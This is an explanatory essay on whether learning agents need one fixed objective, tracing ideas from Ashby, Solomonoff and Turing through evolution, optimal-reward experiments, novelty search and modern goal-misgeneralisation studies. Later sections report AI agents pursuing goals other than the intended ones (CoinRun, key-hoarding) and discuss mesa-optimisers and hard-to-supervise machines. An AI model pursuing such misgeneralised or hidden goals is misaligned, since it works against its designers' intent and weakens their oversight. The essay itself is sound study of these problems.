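# Does a learning agent need one fixed objective, or can it learn its goals by watching people?

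## The question and the words it depends on

A learning system is anything whose behaviour changes with experience, such as a child, a dog, or a program that gets better at chess by playing it. People who build such systems and people who study natural ones disagree about what a learner must have before it can start learning. Some think it needs a single measure of success from the start, and that all its other goals develop from that measure. Others think it can learn many goals by watching what people do. The answer matters for value learning, the attempt to design a system that learns what people want or value and acts on what it learns.

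In the plainest sense, an objective is a measure for scoring outcomes or behaviour. The argument for building a learner around one fixed objective starts from the premise that learning is change, and most changes to a working system make it worse. The learner therefore needs a measure of success to separate improvements from damage. It needs a single measure because aims conflict. A courier who cares about both speed and safety must eventually decide how much speed to give up for safety, which puts both on one scale. The measure must also stay fixed, because a learner free to rewrite it could succeed at anything by lowering the standard. The usual example is natural selection, where the measure is reproduction rate and the results include eyes, wings and parental care.

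Richard Sutton is the best-known critic of learning by imitation. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that real learning means doing things and seeing what happens, whereas a language model learns from records of what people did in particular situations. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us".

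The opposing case starts from the limits of what people can specify in writing. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) describes tasks that people perform easily but can't fully explain, so they can supply examples but no precise specification. People often can't specify their aims precisely either. Nobody has written out what makes a good dinner guest, yet most children learn to be an acceptable one by spending time around other people. A learner that watches people picks up both the aim and the means, and an early mistake in a formula doesn't permanently commit it to the wrong aim. Sutton did not agree with a modest version of this argument from Patel, who said that imitation gives a model a good starting guess about reasonable ways to approach problems, so that it gets some answers right and can then build on them by trial and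 error.

Barto and Dietterich also describe tasks that people can score but hardly anyone can perform well, such as master-level chess or running a national power grid. This helps explain why people who argue for a fixed objective often use chess as an example, while those who argue for learning goals by watching people often use manners.

### One number, never changing, set in advance

"A single fixed objective" combines three requirements: the objective is a scalar, meaning a single number rather than a list of numbers; it never changes; and somebody specifies it before learning starts. Any of these can hold without the others.

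*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) notes that engineers can write a learning program's scoring rule by hand or train a neural network to predict how a person would rate a given piece of behaviour. The network outputs a single number, but engineers didn't write the rule behind it, which the network learned from the ratings. If they later collect new ratings and retrain the network, the rule changes as well.

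Animals may be another case in which a single measure of value guides behaviour but does not stay fixed. According to *Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, much of the neuroscience of motivation holds that a common currency of value steers an animal's choices. But the internal scoring that produces this currency evolves from generation to generation, and *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this process has no clear end point. Learning does not require the scoring to change, however. The same paper presents a fixed scoring rule for simulated creatures that always favours survival and reproduction, though it is not guaranteed to be the best such rule.

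Now the reverse. A hospital asks a scheduling program to keep down both waiting times and staff overtime, writes both measures into the contract, and never touches them again. Schedule A gives a 20-minute wait and 6 hours of overtime. Schedule B gives 35 minutes and 2 hours. Both beat a schedule with 40 minutes and 7 hours, but neither beats the other until somebody decides what a minute of waiting is worth. The objective is fixed and the hospital specified it in advance, and it still isn't one number. (Sutton's reward hypothesis is the claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward; Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argue that some natural tasks do not fit.)

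Once these properties are separated, each argument for a fixed objective seems to support only some of them. The courier's dilemma is a reason to have one scale when making a choice, but it has no bearing on whether the scale should be the same next year. The worry about lowering the bar is a reason to prevent the learner from changing the measure, though somebody else could still revise it. The need to tell improvements from damage shows only that some measure is in use, even if nobody has ever written it down.

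### Where an objective can sit

The word "objective" can also refer to the training criterion, the reward, or the agent's own goal. The training criterion is the measure used to decide which changes to a system, or which variants of it, are kept. Reward is the number that a reinforcement learner receives after each step and is trained to accumulate. The agent's own goal is the outcome that its choices aim at, which may differ from the training criterion.

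A thermostat seems to have a goal of sorts, though it doesn't learn and so has no training criterion or reward. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) points out that one can predict a thermostat by treating it as an agent that will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room has reached the desired temperature. He also shows how little this description attributes to the thermostat, since the same mechanism, connected to different inputs and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a way to tell richer cases from poorer ones in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many different ways, triggered by different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. What they have in common is the food. A thermostat only opens or closes a switch,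 and one simple mechanical explanation covers everything it does, so talk of its goal adds little. Whatever goal it has, a person set it with a dial and may later change it.

Suppose a chess program learns from its own games, receiving a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training criterion is the average reward over many games, and the training procedure keeps the adjustments that raise it. The reward and the criterion are nearly the same here, which is probably why people confuse them. The program's own goal can differ from both. If every opponent in training resigned on losing the queen, a program that only tried to capture queens could win as often as one that tried to checkmate, and the criterion would not distinguish them. The difference would appear in the first game against an opponent who played on after losing the queen.

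The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a real case much like this one. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain why training alone cannot rule this out. Once training ends, the system's actions depend on what the system has learned and no longer on the training criterion. The criterion guarantees only that what the system learned scored well during training.

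The trained dog shows that the different objectives can belong to different parties. An owner wants the dog to sit at the kerb and gives it a biscuit whenever it does. The owner's test of whether the dog sat before the road decides which habits last, so it serves as the training criterion. Most people would call the biscuit the reward, but Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, insist that an animal always generates its reward signals internally, for example in its dopamine system. The biscuit is an event that triggers the signal. The dog's own goal may be the biscuit, the owner's approval, or by now just sitting. Seeing whether the dog still sits when the owner has no biscuits would partly settle which.

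*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes two sources of the reward function, the rule that turns situations into rewards. Biologists trace an animal's reward function back to evolution, so a dog likes biscuits without its owner having arranged it, while in artificial intelligence an engineer supplies the function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats separately the case where a designer has the preferences and a different agent does the learning.

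Singh and colleagues ran a small simulation that separates the training criterion from the reward. An agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one point of fitness, the experimenters' measure of how well a life went. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at every step. The experimenters had agents learn by trial and error under each of 3,240 reward functions.

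The winning reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being neither, and 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry. A hungry agent therefore got 0.04 less reward if it was also thirsty, even though thirst doesn't count toward fitness. Every function that beat the best function based on fitness alone penalized thirst in some way. But when the penalty was too large, some functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time and left them with lower fitness.

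The reward that best served the criterion was different from the criterion itself. This result comes from a toy world and a slow learner. An agent with endless time to explore should in principle do just as well when rewarded by the criterion directly, but real learners have limited time. A reward function that "never changes" can also lead an agent to pursue different things at different times. This one sent the agent to water at one moment and to food at the next, so a shift in what a creature is after doesn't prove that its objective has changed.

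Researchers disagree about how the reward relates to the agent's own goal. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a person rewards a machine for putting rubbish in a bin, training reinforces spotting rubbish and grabbing it. The machine may never have thought about reward, so training may not have reinforced any such thought. Turner limits the claim to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a model of the world, and he expects some agents to care weakly about reward. He had not yet worked out what happens when the learner starts as a language model.

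*Two notions of a goal* accepts most of this but adds an objection. An agent that is still learning has to choose between pursuing what it already knows how to get and trying something that might be better, and it needs a quantity for comparing them. Reward, or an estimate of it, looks like the obvious candidate. The objection seems right for agents that never stop learning, but it applies little to a system whose training has ended. Even for agents that keep learning, it shows only that reward guides the search. The agent could use reward to compare bins and pavements without wanting reward for its own sake.

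A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. If a fresh loaf is assigned 10, a stale loaf 6 and no bread 0, someone choosing between the stale loaf and a coin toss for the fresh loaf or nothing should take the stale loaf, because half of 10 is only 5. These numbers describe preferences the agent already has, provided those preferences are consistent enough for such numbers to exist, whereas an agent receives a reward during learning and is changed by it.

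### What to aim at and how to get there

Learning what to aim at is different from learning how to achieve it. A chess program's designer sets the aim at the start, and the program is then supposed to learn only how to achieve it. By contrast, a new employee may already know how to run a meeting but still need to learn what the firm cares about.

People who say that machines can acquire "general problem-solving goals" from human examples could mean a range of ends, such as being on time, keeping the peace or having fresh bread in the house. Or they could mean methods that serve almost any end, such as breaking a problem into parts, looking for a shorter way or asking somebody who knows. Patel's argument about imitation concerns methods. Even if he is right that a machine can absorb reasonable ways to approach problems from people, it wouldn't follow that the machine had also absorbed ends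 worth using them for. Somebody could accept his whole argument and still insist that a designer write the objective by hand.

The line between ends and means blurs. In the grid simulation, drinking improves fitness only by making eating possible. The best reward function nevertheless penalises thirst directly, so relief from thirst becomes something close to an end for the learner.

### A woman walks to work

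A woman walks to work every morning by an 8-minute route that passes a bakery, although a 5-minute route exists. A machine watches her and stores each walk as a demonstration, which is a record of what a person did in a situation, given to a learner as an example. The records show where and when she turned, but not what she was thinking or whether she knows about the shorter route.

The machine could learn the route turn by turn. It could infer an aim from her behaviour, by learning that she likes the bakery enough to spend an extra 3 minutes a day on it. Or it could learn a method of finding routes that would work even in a town neither of them has seen.

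A machine that watches a woman walk to work past a bakery each morning could learn her route, her liking for the bakery, or only how to find routes. Her walks fit all three equally well as long as the office and the bakery stay where they are. If the bakery moves two streets away, a machine that has learned the route still goes past the empty shop, while one that has learned a liking for the bakery goes to the new address. A machine that has learned only how to find routes can't do anything until someone gives it a destination and a measure of which routes are better.

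## Early learning machines: a built-in criterion or worked human examples

In the summer of 1956, scientists met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire to discuss how to build a thinking machine, and the meeting gave artificial intelligence its name. Two of the speakers had very different ideas about what a learning machine needs. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, had built a device that rearranged its own wiring until it met a condition he had chosen. Ray Solomonoff, who worked for a research company in New York, had designed a machine that would learn arithmetic from problems people had already solved. *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff, 1956) describes that design in detail.

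The contrast between them is one we draw in hindsight. Solomonoff did not discuss reproduction rate, or any other evolutionary measure, as a goal for a machine in his paper. He was trying to explain how new ideas come from old ones.

### Searching until the test passes

Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* quotes from the notes that Ray Solomonoff and another participant, Trenchard More, took on Ashby's talk. Ashby's device, the homeostat, had four connected units, each with a magnetic needle. The needles stayed near the centre while the system was stable. If a needle swung far enough to hit a stop, the machine moved one or more stepping switches, which changed how the units fed into each other. It then ran with the new wiring, and kept changing the wiring until the needles settled.

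Unlike a thermostat, Ashby's homeostat could find a response that he had never worked out, but he had fixed in advance what counted as success.

The notes also list two weaknesses. The homeostat had no memory of its earlier solutions, so if it learned to handle situation A and then situation B, relearning A took as long as the first time. The time it needed also grew exponentially with the number of units. If each unit had ten possible settings, four units would have 10,000 combinations and eight would have 100 million.

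Ashby was fascinated by the idea that a table of random numbers contains everything one could want, so that the only problem is selection. He wanted to start slowly, like organic evolution, and work up to more complex things. John McCarthy, one of the meeting's organisers, thought the real problem was how to speed up the search. His concern seems more serious for anyone relying on a built-in criterion. The homeostat's test, stability, could show when the machine had reached a solution but gave almost no help in finding one.

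R. M. Friedberg of IBM had a similar problem with computer programs in *A Learning Machine: Part I* (1958). He simulated a small computer and had a separate procedure run its program on a simple task, check the answer and alter the instructions, sometimes at random. For each place in the program, the procedure favoured the instruction that had most often been there when the program succeeded. Friedberg reported only limited success. The procedure judged the program only as a whole, so an instruction could get credit for a success it did not contribute to.

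The biological version of this position appears in a somewhat later report from the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory. Conant (1972), in *Synergy and Artificial Intelligence*, called survival the "major goal and reward" of biological systems, and the only final judge of standards of excellence. He traced instincts, drives, social customs and value systems to evolutionary processes that tend to increase the capacity to survive. (Whether survival is even the right name for what natural selection favours is a separate question.)

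But Conant's own definition of a goal does not mention survival. He defined a system's goals as the kinds of event that its organisation makes more frequent than chance would predict. By that definition, the homeostat has the goal of keeping its needles central, and a cook who reliably burns the toast, even if by mistake, has the goal of burning it. Conant also did not think that computers would have to learn everything by struggling to survive. He expected people to teach them more or less directly once they could understand language.

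### Arithmetic from worked examples

Solomonoff's machine starts with problems that somebody has already solved correctly. Each one is a grid of 7 rows and 10 columns containing digits, symbols such as = and +, and blanks. The machine stores these grids and then, without being told what the symbols mean, has to fill in one or more missing squares in another grid.

It makes predictions using small patterns of symbols, such as "a 1 goes below a 1". It checks each pattern against every grid it has stored, and one counterexample reduces the pattern's score to zero. Solomonoff called this score the pattern's utility, although it rates patterns and is not a utility function over outcomes. For a pattern with no counterexamples, the utility is roughly how often it has applied to missing squares so far.

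His paper follows the machine through twenty problems. In the first few, = means that the lower row copies the upper one:

```
Problem 1     Problem 2     Problem 3       Problem 4
= 1 0 1       = 0 ?         = 0 0 1 1       = 0 0 1 1 0
  1 0 1         0 1           0 ? 1 1         0 0 ? 1 0
```

Problem 1 is complete, so the machine just stores it. At Problem 2 it has individual symbols but no patterns, so it starts with the simplest patterns possible, such as "every square holds a 1". None of them fits Problem 1. Next it builds pairs. Three pairs fit everything it has seen, and all three correctly predict a 1. One reflects the real rule that the rows match, while the other two fit by accident, such as "a 1 comes after a 0".

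Problem 3 rules out those coincidences but leaves two pairs that give different answers for the missing square. Neither pair has a track record, so the machine makes no prediction. By Problem 4, the machine has a counterexample to the bad pair, and it answers 1.

After one more copying problem, Solomonoff introduces the symbol ~, which means that every 0 in the upper row becomes a 1 in the lower row and every 1 becomes a 0. He shows four completed examples and then asks for the missing digit here:

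```
~ ? 1 1
  1 0 0
```

The pairs no longer work, because the rows match under = and differ under ~, so the machine has to build patterns of three symbols. It finds that the pattern of ~ next to a 0 above a 1 fits every grid so far, and outputs 0.

The machine doesn't build these patterns blindly. It keeps utilities for the pieces it builds patterns from and for the ways of arranging them, and combines these into a first estimate for each new pattern. Experience then corrects the estimate:

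U = (C + W × p) / (τ + W)

Here p is the first estimate, W is its weight, C is the number of missing squares to which the pattern has applied, and τ is the total number of missing squares so far. Suppose the first estimate is 0.2 with a weight of 10, and the pattern has applied to 6 of 20 missing squares. Its utility is then (6 + 2) / 30, or about 0.27, which lies between the estimate of 0.2 and the observed rate of 0.3. As τ grows, the first estimate matters less.

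This let the machine use old solutions to find new ones, which the homeostat could not do. But Solomonoff admitted that the machine still searched exhaustively and that this was not very efficient. When he presented the idea at Dartmouth, McCarthy worried about how long some of the searches would take.

People supply the problems, the correct answers and the order in which the machine sees them. Solomonoff supplied the rule for scoring patterns, which measures how well a pattern predicts missing digits. New examples change a pattern's score, and the machine also adjusts the coefficients it uses to estimate the value of new patterns, but no example can change what the rule measures. Solomonoff hoped that a later version would work on improving its own methods of prediction, and a new method would still have to predict well to count as an improvement.

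So this machine also has a built-in criterion, and it needs one to learn anything from the human examples. It learns the meaning of = and ~ from people, but it doesn't learn a goal from them.

### What the examples leave open

The fifteenth problem shows why the scoring rule matters so much:

```
~ 0 0 1 1
  1 1 ? 0
```

Solomonoff wanted the machine to connect ~ with swapping the digits. Instead it used a pattern of four neighbouring digits. The column to the left of the missing square has a 1 below a 0, which shows that the rows don't match, so the machine could get the right answer without using ~. It chose this pattern because the pattern was easy to build from pieces with high utility. Solomonoff expected the machine to learn the connection with ~ only when it met problems it couldn't solve more simply.

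On this problem, then, the teacher and the machine reached the same answer using different rules. The teacher can add examples that distinguish the rules, but only after noticing that this is necessary. Until then, the machine chooses a rule using the ranking of patterns its designer gave it.

The machine also depended on its teachers making no mistakes. Because one counterexample reduced a pattern's utility to zero, one wrongly worked sum could make the machine discard a correct rule. Solomonoff acknowledged this and proposed a probabilistic version, in which an occasional error would do less harm. In a 1980 note on the manuscript, he wrote that some important difficulties with the model probably came from the way it calculated utility.

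The machine was only a design on paper. Solomonoff worked out by hand how it would respond to the twenty problems, and a running program might have revealed difficulties he missed. He said it could learn only the most elementary arithmetic. According to Grace Solomonoff, Herbert Simon, who was at Dartmouth with a program for proving theorems in logic, later praised the imagination behind this plan to have a machine learn many kinds of things from solved problems.

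### How a person works a problem

Solomonoff thought most researchers were going too deeply into single problems. According to the Dartmouth notes that Grace Solomonoff quotes, he wanted to look lightly at many problems that people can solve and find out what they have in common. He also wanted to emphasise "how human works problem rather than easy trick ways" that might suit only one set of problems.

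This proposal is about methods, and it has the researcher, rather than the machine, watch people. Solomonoff believed that a person tries simple methods first, remembers the ones that work, and combines them when the problems get harder. He designed the machine to treat patterns the same way. The machine mostly sees finished answers and doesn't see how anybody got them.

Addition is an exception. Solomonoff proposed to show it like this, in binary:

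```
+ 1 1 0 1 0     first number (26)
  0 1 1 0 1     second number (13)
1 1 0 0 0 0     carries
1 0 0 1 1 1     sum (39)
```

The third row holds the digits that a person would carry while adding. With that row in the grid, a small pattern can predict each digit from its neighbours. Solomonoff wasn't sure that the machine could learn addition without the carry row. Seeing a person's steps can evidently teach a learner something that the answer alone can't, at least when the learner has only simple patterns.

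### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing had already proposed a mixture of the two approaches in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested building a machine more like a child's mind and then educating it, rather than writing a program that imitates an adult mind. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments would make it less likely to.

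Turing compared changes to the child machine with mutations, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. He hoped that an intelligent experimenter would get results faster than evolution. In this plan, the machine's response to reward and punishment signals is built in, but a person decides when to send them. The teacher does not have to write down a standard and can raise it over time.

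Turing thought that rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, because the information a pupil can get from them is limited by how many times the teacher uses them. A child learning a poem that way would have to guess at every word. Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. Rewards and punishments would train the machine to obey the orders, and the teacher could then use orders for much of the teaching.

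Turing's point helps explain why Friedberg's learner had so much difficulty. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information. One of Solomonoff's grids has 70 squares, each with nine possible symbols, so it could in principle carry about 222 bits. Real grids carried far less because most of the squares were blank, but a worked example can still contain much more information than a verdict. Turing's machine could use both, though an order would have no effect until reward and punishment had taught the machine to obey.

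### The purpose put into the machine

A homeostat with the wrong criterion for stability could do little harm. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was thinking about faster and more powerful systems when he wrote *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that people who start a machine they can't effectively interfere with afterwards had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

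People usually quote Wiener's warning against badly written objectives, but it also applies to teaching by example. Solomonoff meant to teach the meaning of ~, but on the fifteenth problem his machine relied on the neighbouring digits. In arithmetic a teacher can notice this and set another problem, but Wiener was worried about cases where there is no time to do so.

Solomonoff had similar concerns from early on. As an undergraduate, he called for a conference on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics but got no response, according to Grace Solomonoff (2026) in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*. In a 1967 report on his research, he discussed the problem of supervising very intelligent machines. *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff* mentions a remedy without describing it, and compares the problem to dealing with ambitious subordinates. That comparison suggests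 a different danger from a badly chosen purpose, since an ambitious subordinate with a clear assignment can still cause trouble by pursuing his own plans.

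## Reproduction rate and the goals that selection produces

Natural selection is the usual example of a single fixed objective, with reproduction rate as its measure. Survival alone, which Conant named instead, can't be right. A tortoise that lives for 150 years without offspring passes on none of its traits, while a Pacific salmon dies after breeding once but leaves thousands of eggs.

### What reproduction rate measures

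A lineage's reproduction rate is its growth factor, the number by which its size multiplies in one unit of time. Suppose that parents need no mate, breed once and then die, and that all their offspring live to breed. In lineage A, each parent has two offspring at age 1, so the lineage doubles every year and its growth factor is 2. In lineage B, each parent has three offspring at age 2, so the lineage triples every two years and its yearly growth factor is √3, or about 1.73. B grows more slowly, even though its parents have more offspring, because they breed later. If each lineage starts with one newborn, after six years A has 64 members and B has 27.

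Breeding early can become a disadvantage. If a disease leaves each parent in both lineages with half a surviving child on average, A halves every year and B every two years, so B becomes the larger share of the population.

Averages can mislead too. Lineage C doubles every year. Lineage D multiplies by 3.5 in wet years and stays the same size in dry ones. If wet and dry years alternate, D's average yearly factor is 2.25, higher than C's 2, but over two years D multiplies by only 3.5 while C multiplies by 4.

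A gene can also spread by making its carrier help relatives who carry copies of the same gene, and biologists use a measure called inclusive fitness to count that help. "Reproduction rate" can therefore refer to any of several related measures, and biologists choose among them according to the circumstances. All of these measures are meant to predict which variants will become more common, so they differ from a standard that somebody wrote down before the process began.

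### Does selection maximise anything?

Even when everyone agrees on the measure, selection can make a population do worse on it. In an imaginary forest where all the plants are short, each has a growth factor of 2. A single tall plant gets extra light and has a factor of 2.5, so tall plants spread. Once every plant is tall, no plant gets extra light but each one still has to grow a trunk, and the factor drops to 1.6, lower than when all the plants were short. Short plants can't spread again, because in deep shade their factor is only 1.

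The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen defends a version of maximisation that can handle cases like this. In his "formal Darwinism" project, he looks for mathematical links between the equations for how gene frequencies change and a description of the organism as if it were choosing a strategy to maximise its inclusive fitness. Any maximising happens at the level of the individual. In the forest, each tall plant is doing the best it can given its tall neighbours, even though all of them would do better if all were short.

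The philosopher Samir Okasha is more doubtful in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He accepts that biologists can usefully treat an organism as an agent with a goal, but only if its parts have evolved to serve a common purpose. He finds no general principle that selection must produce fitness maximisers. Some genes work against the common purpose by getting into far more than half of their carrier's sperm, so they can spread even while making the carrier less fertile.

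Okasha's caution matters more here than Grafen's links, because building a learner the way evolution supposedly built animals requires selection on one measure to reliably produce success on that measure. The forest example shows that it doesn't always. Both men also discuss organisms as behaving *as if* they had goals, without claiming that a tree wants anything.

### Animals don't have to want what selection favours

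John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are better described as executing adaptations than as maximising fitness. A taste for sugar helped human ancestors find ripe fruit, and people still have it in supermarkets, where it does them little good. Selection favoured the pursuit of sex and closeness because it led to children, but couples who use contraception pursue both while trying not to have children.

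So natural selection can be a single criterion without being anybody's goal. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) used a simulation to test whether creatures could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. The creatures inherited a way of evaluating their own situation and learned during their lives to act in ways that improved the evaluation. Those with bad evaluations learned the wrong things and tended to die out. Populations were more likely to last to the end of the simulation with both evolution and learning than with either alone.

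The creatures did have a built-in measure, which supports the view that a learner needs one from the start. But selection produced that measure, and it scored things a creature could sense, which did not include its lineage's growth factor.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto turned this idea into an optimisation problem. Let A be an agent, including its learning method and all its limitations, and let R be the set of reward functions it could have. P is the range of environments it might be born into, with their probabilities. A life produces a history h, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The optimal reward function is

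r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)]

where E is the average over environments drawn from P and over the lives that agent A leads in them while learning from r. In plain terms, give the agent a reward function, let it live many lives, average its fitness, and repeat with every other reward function. Then keep the best one.

R includes the function that rewards fitness directly, so by definition the best function in R can't do worse than that. The experiments measure how much better it can do. In the hungry-thirsty simulation, the positions of food and water differed from life to life, and each agent had to learn them. The best function's penalty for thirst reflected what was true in every life.

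Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe a more dramatic case in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. One worm is at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats.

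The bird builds a model of its world from experience and plans with it, but the model is based on the false assumption that the bird can see everything relevant. After eating a few worms, the bird predicts worms in places where it found them before. The experimenters gave the bird a reward with two parts. The first is for having just eaten. The second is 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action on that square. Repeating an action after 10 steps gives 0.9, and after 100 steps 0.99.

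| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on not repeating | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its whole life. It got stuck following its bad predictions and did far worse than a bird that moved at random. The reward function that led to the most worms eaten gave 0.147 for eating and about 0.89 for an action the bird hadn't taken for 10 steps, so it rewarded variety more than eating.

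Another of their experiments produced something like play. Closed boxes contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalised hunger less while a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05), so the agent practised on empty boxes for the first half of its life and was ready when the food appeared. An agent with the best fitness-based reward only began to learn that opening boxes leads to food once the food was there.

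These rewards work better than rewarding fitness itself because they compensate for an agent's weaknesses, such as a short life or a poor model of the world. An agent without those weaknesses wouldn't need them. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do strictly better by wanting only as many descendants as possible than by also valuing food and sex. So the case for rewarding something other than the criterion gets weaker as learners get more capable, but it may never go away, since no real agent understands the world that well.

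A defender of the single objective can reply that there is still one number at each level, fitness at one and reward at the other. Satinder Singh himself later co-wrote *Reward is enough* with Sutton and others (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), where they hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The reply is correct about the simulations, but they can't be evidence for it or for Sutton's reward hypothesis, because the experimenters defined both fitness and reward as single numbers before they started. The reply also gives up the stronger claim that the same number should serve at both levels, since the most successful bird's reward differed from the fitness measure by which the experimenters judged it.

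### When chasing the objective doesn't work

The birds still got some reward for eating, but Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried leaving the objective out of the search altogether. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved programs to control a simulated robot, continuing until one could get through a maze. The obvious way to run such a search is to keep the programs whose robots finish closest to the exit.

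This fails in some mazes. Suppose one robot drives straight towards the exit and stops at a wall 10 centimetres from it. Another sets off the opposite way, down the only corridor that leads round the wall, and stops 60 centimetres from the exit. The search keeps the first robot's program and discards the second's, although the second robot was on the right route. Lehman and Stanley use the term "deception" for cases like this, where improving the score leads away from what the score is supposed to measure.

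Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, keeps programs whose robots behave differently from earlier ones, for instance by finishing somewhere new. Once earlier robots have finished in the dead ends, a robot can only do something new by going further through the maze. Novelty search solved the mazes faster than the search for the exit. In a harder maze, novelty search nearly always succeeded, while the search for the exit almost always failed. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search also did significantly better at evolving a two-legged walker.

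An objective can be good for judging results but terrible for guiding a search. Ashby's homeostat had a similar problem. Lehman and Stanley's results don't show that a learner can do without any measure, because novelty is itself a measure, and a person has to decide which differences count. If the programs got credit for moving their wheels in new ways, they could keep producing novel behaviour without making progress. The experimenters also needed the original objective to recognise a successful robot. The maze limited the number of places where a robot could finish, whereas in an open field robots could keep finding new places for ever.

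### From evolution to trained networks

Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a modern neural network's internal numbers until the network scores well, rather than writing its behaviour directly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* considers the case where the resulting network itself searches for ways to achieve something. It calls the training procedure the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser. The two could be searching for different things, as evolution and the couple with the contraceptives are. Not every network is a mesa-optimiser. A program that labels photographs is the result of optimisation, but it generally doesn't optimise anything itself.

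*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic demonstration of a network with the wrong goal, using a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies. It receives 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The layout changes from level to level, so the agent can't memorise a route, but in training the coin is always at the right-hand end. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but usually ran straight past the coin.

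The reward was correct and gave points only for coins, both in training and afterwards. But in the training levels, getting the coin and going right earned exactly the same points, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

They found several examples of this. One agent had learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys, and it learned in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had come to treat keys as something like an end in themselves, much as the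 hungry-thirsty agents did with relief from thirst.

It isn't clear that the CoinRun agent had one wrong goal. The part of it that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to expect reward at a particular location. The agent also didn't ignore the coin completely, since it picked up more coins than it would have bumped into if they were invisible.

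The CoinRun experiments are now old, and their agents were small networks trained on only one game. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin in the changed levels without any new information about reward.

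The fixes depended on somebody noticing that "coin" and "right" coincided in training, just as Solomonoff's teacher had to notice that his machine was getting the correct answers without using ~. Nobody can list every such coincidence in the training of a system that writes software and answers questions about law. More varied training still helps, because it breaks up coincidences nobody has listed.

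### Does the agent want its reward?

The CoinRun agent didn't pursue the intended goal, but it didn't seek reward for its own sake either. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents generally won't. Turner's strict test for a "reward optimiser" is whether an agent would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

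Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want it, just as evolution selected for inclusive fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for everything that always comes with it. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, the agents that do well could want the goal, the reward or red things.

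This counterexample refutes the claim that selecting for something must produce agents that want it. But evolution is a single case, so we can infer little from it about how often training will produce reward-seekers. Turner seems to agree, and says only that the selection argument is too weak to settle the matter by itself.

Some learning methods are also guaranteed by theorems to eventually find the behaviour that collects the most reward. Turner points out that these guarantees require an agent to explore thoroughly. If they applied to people, everyone would end up taking whichever drug was most rewarding, however far they had to travel for it. Real agents avoid most of the actions they could try, and an AI that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

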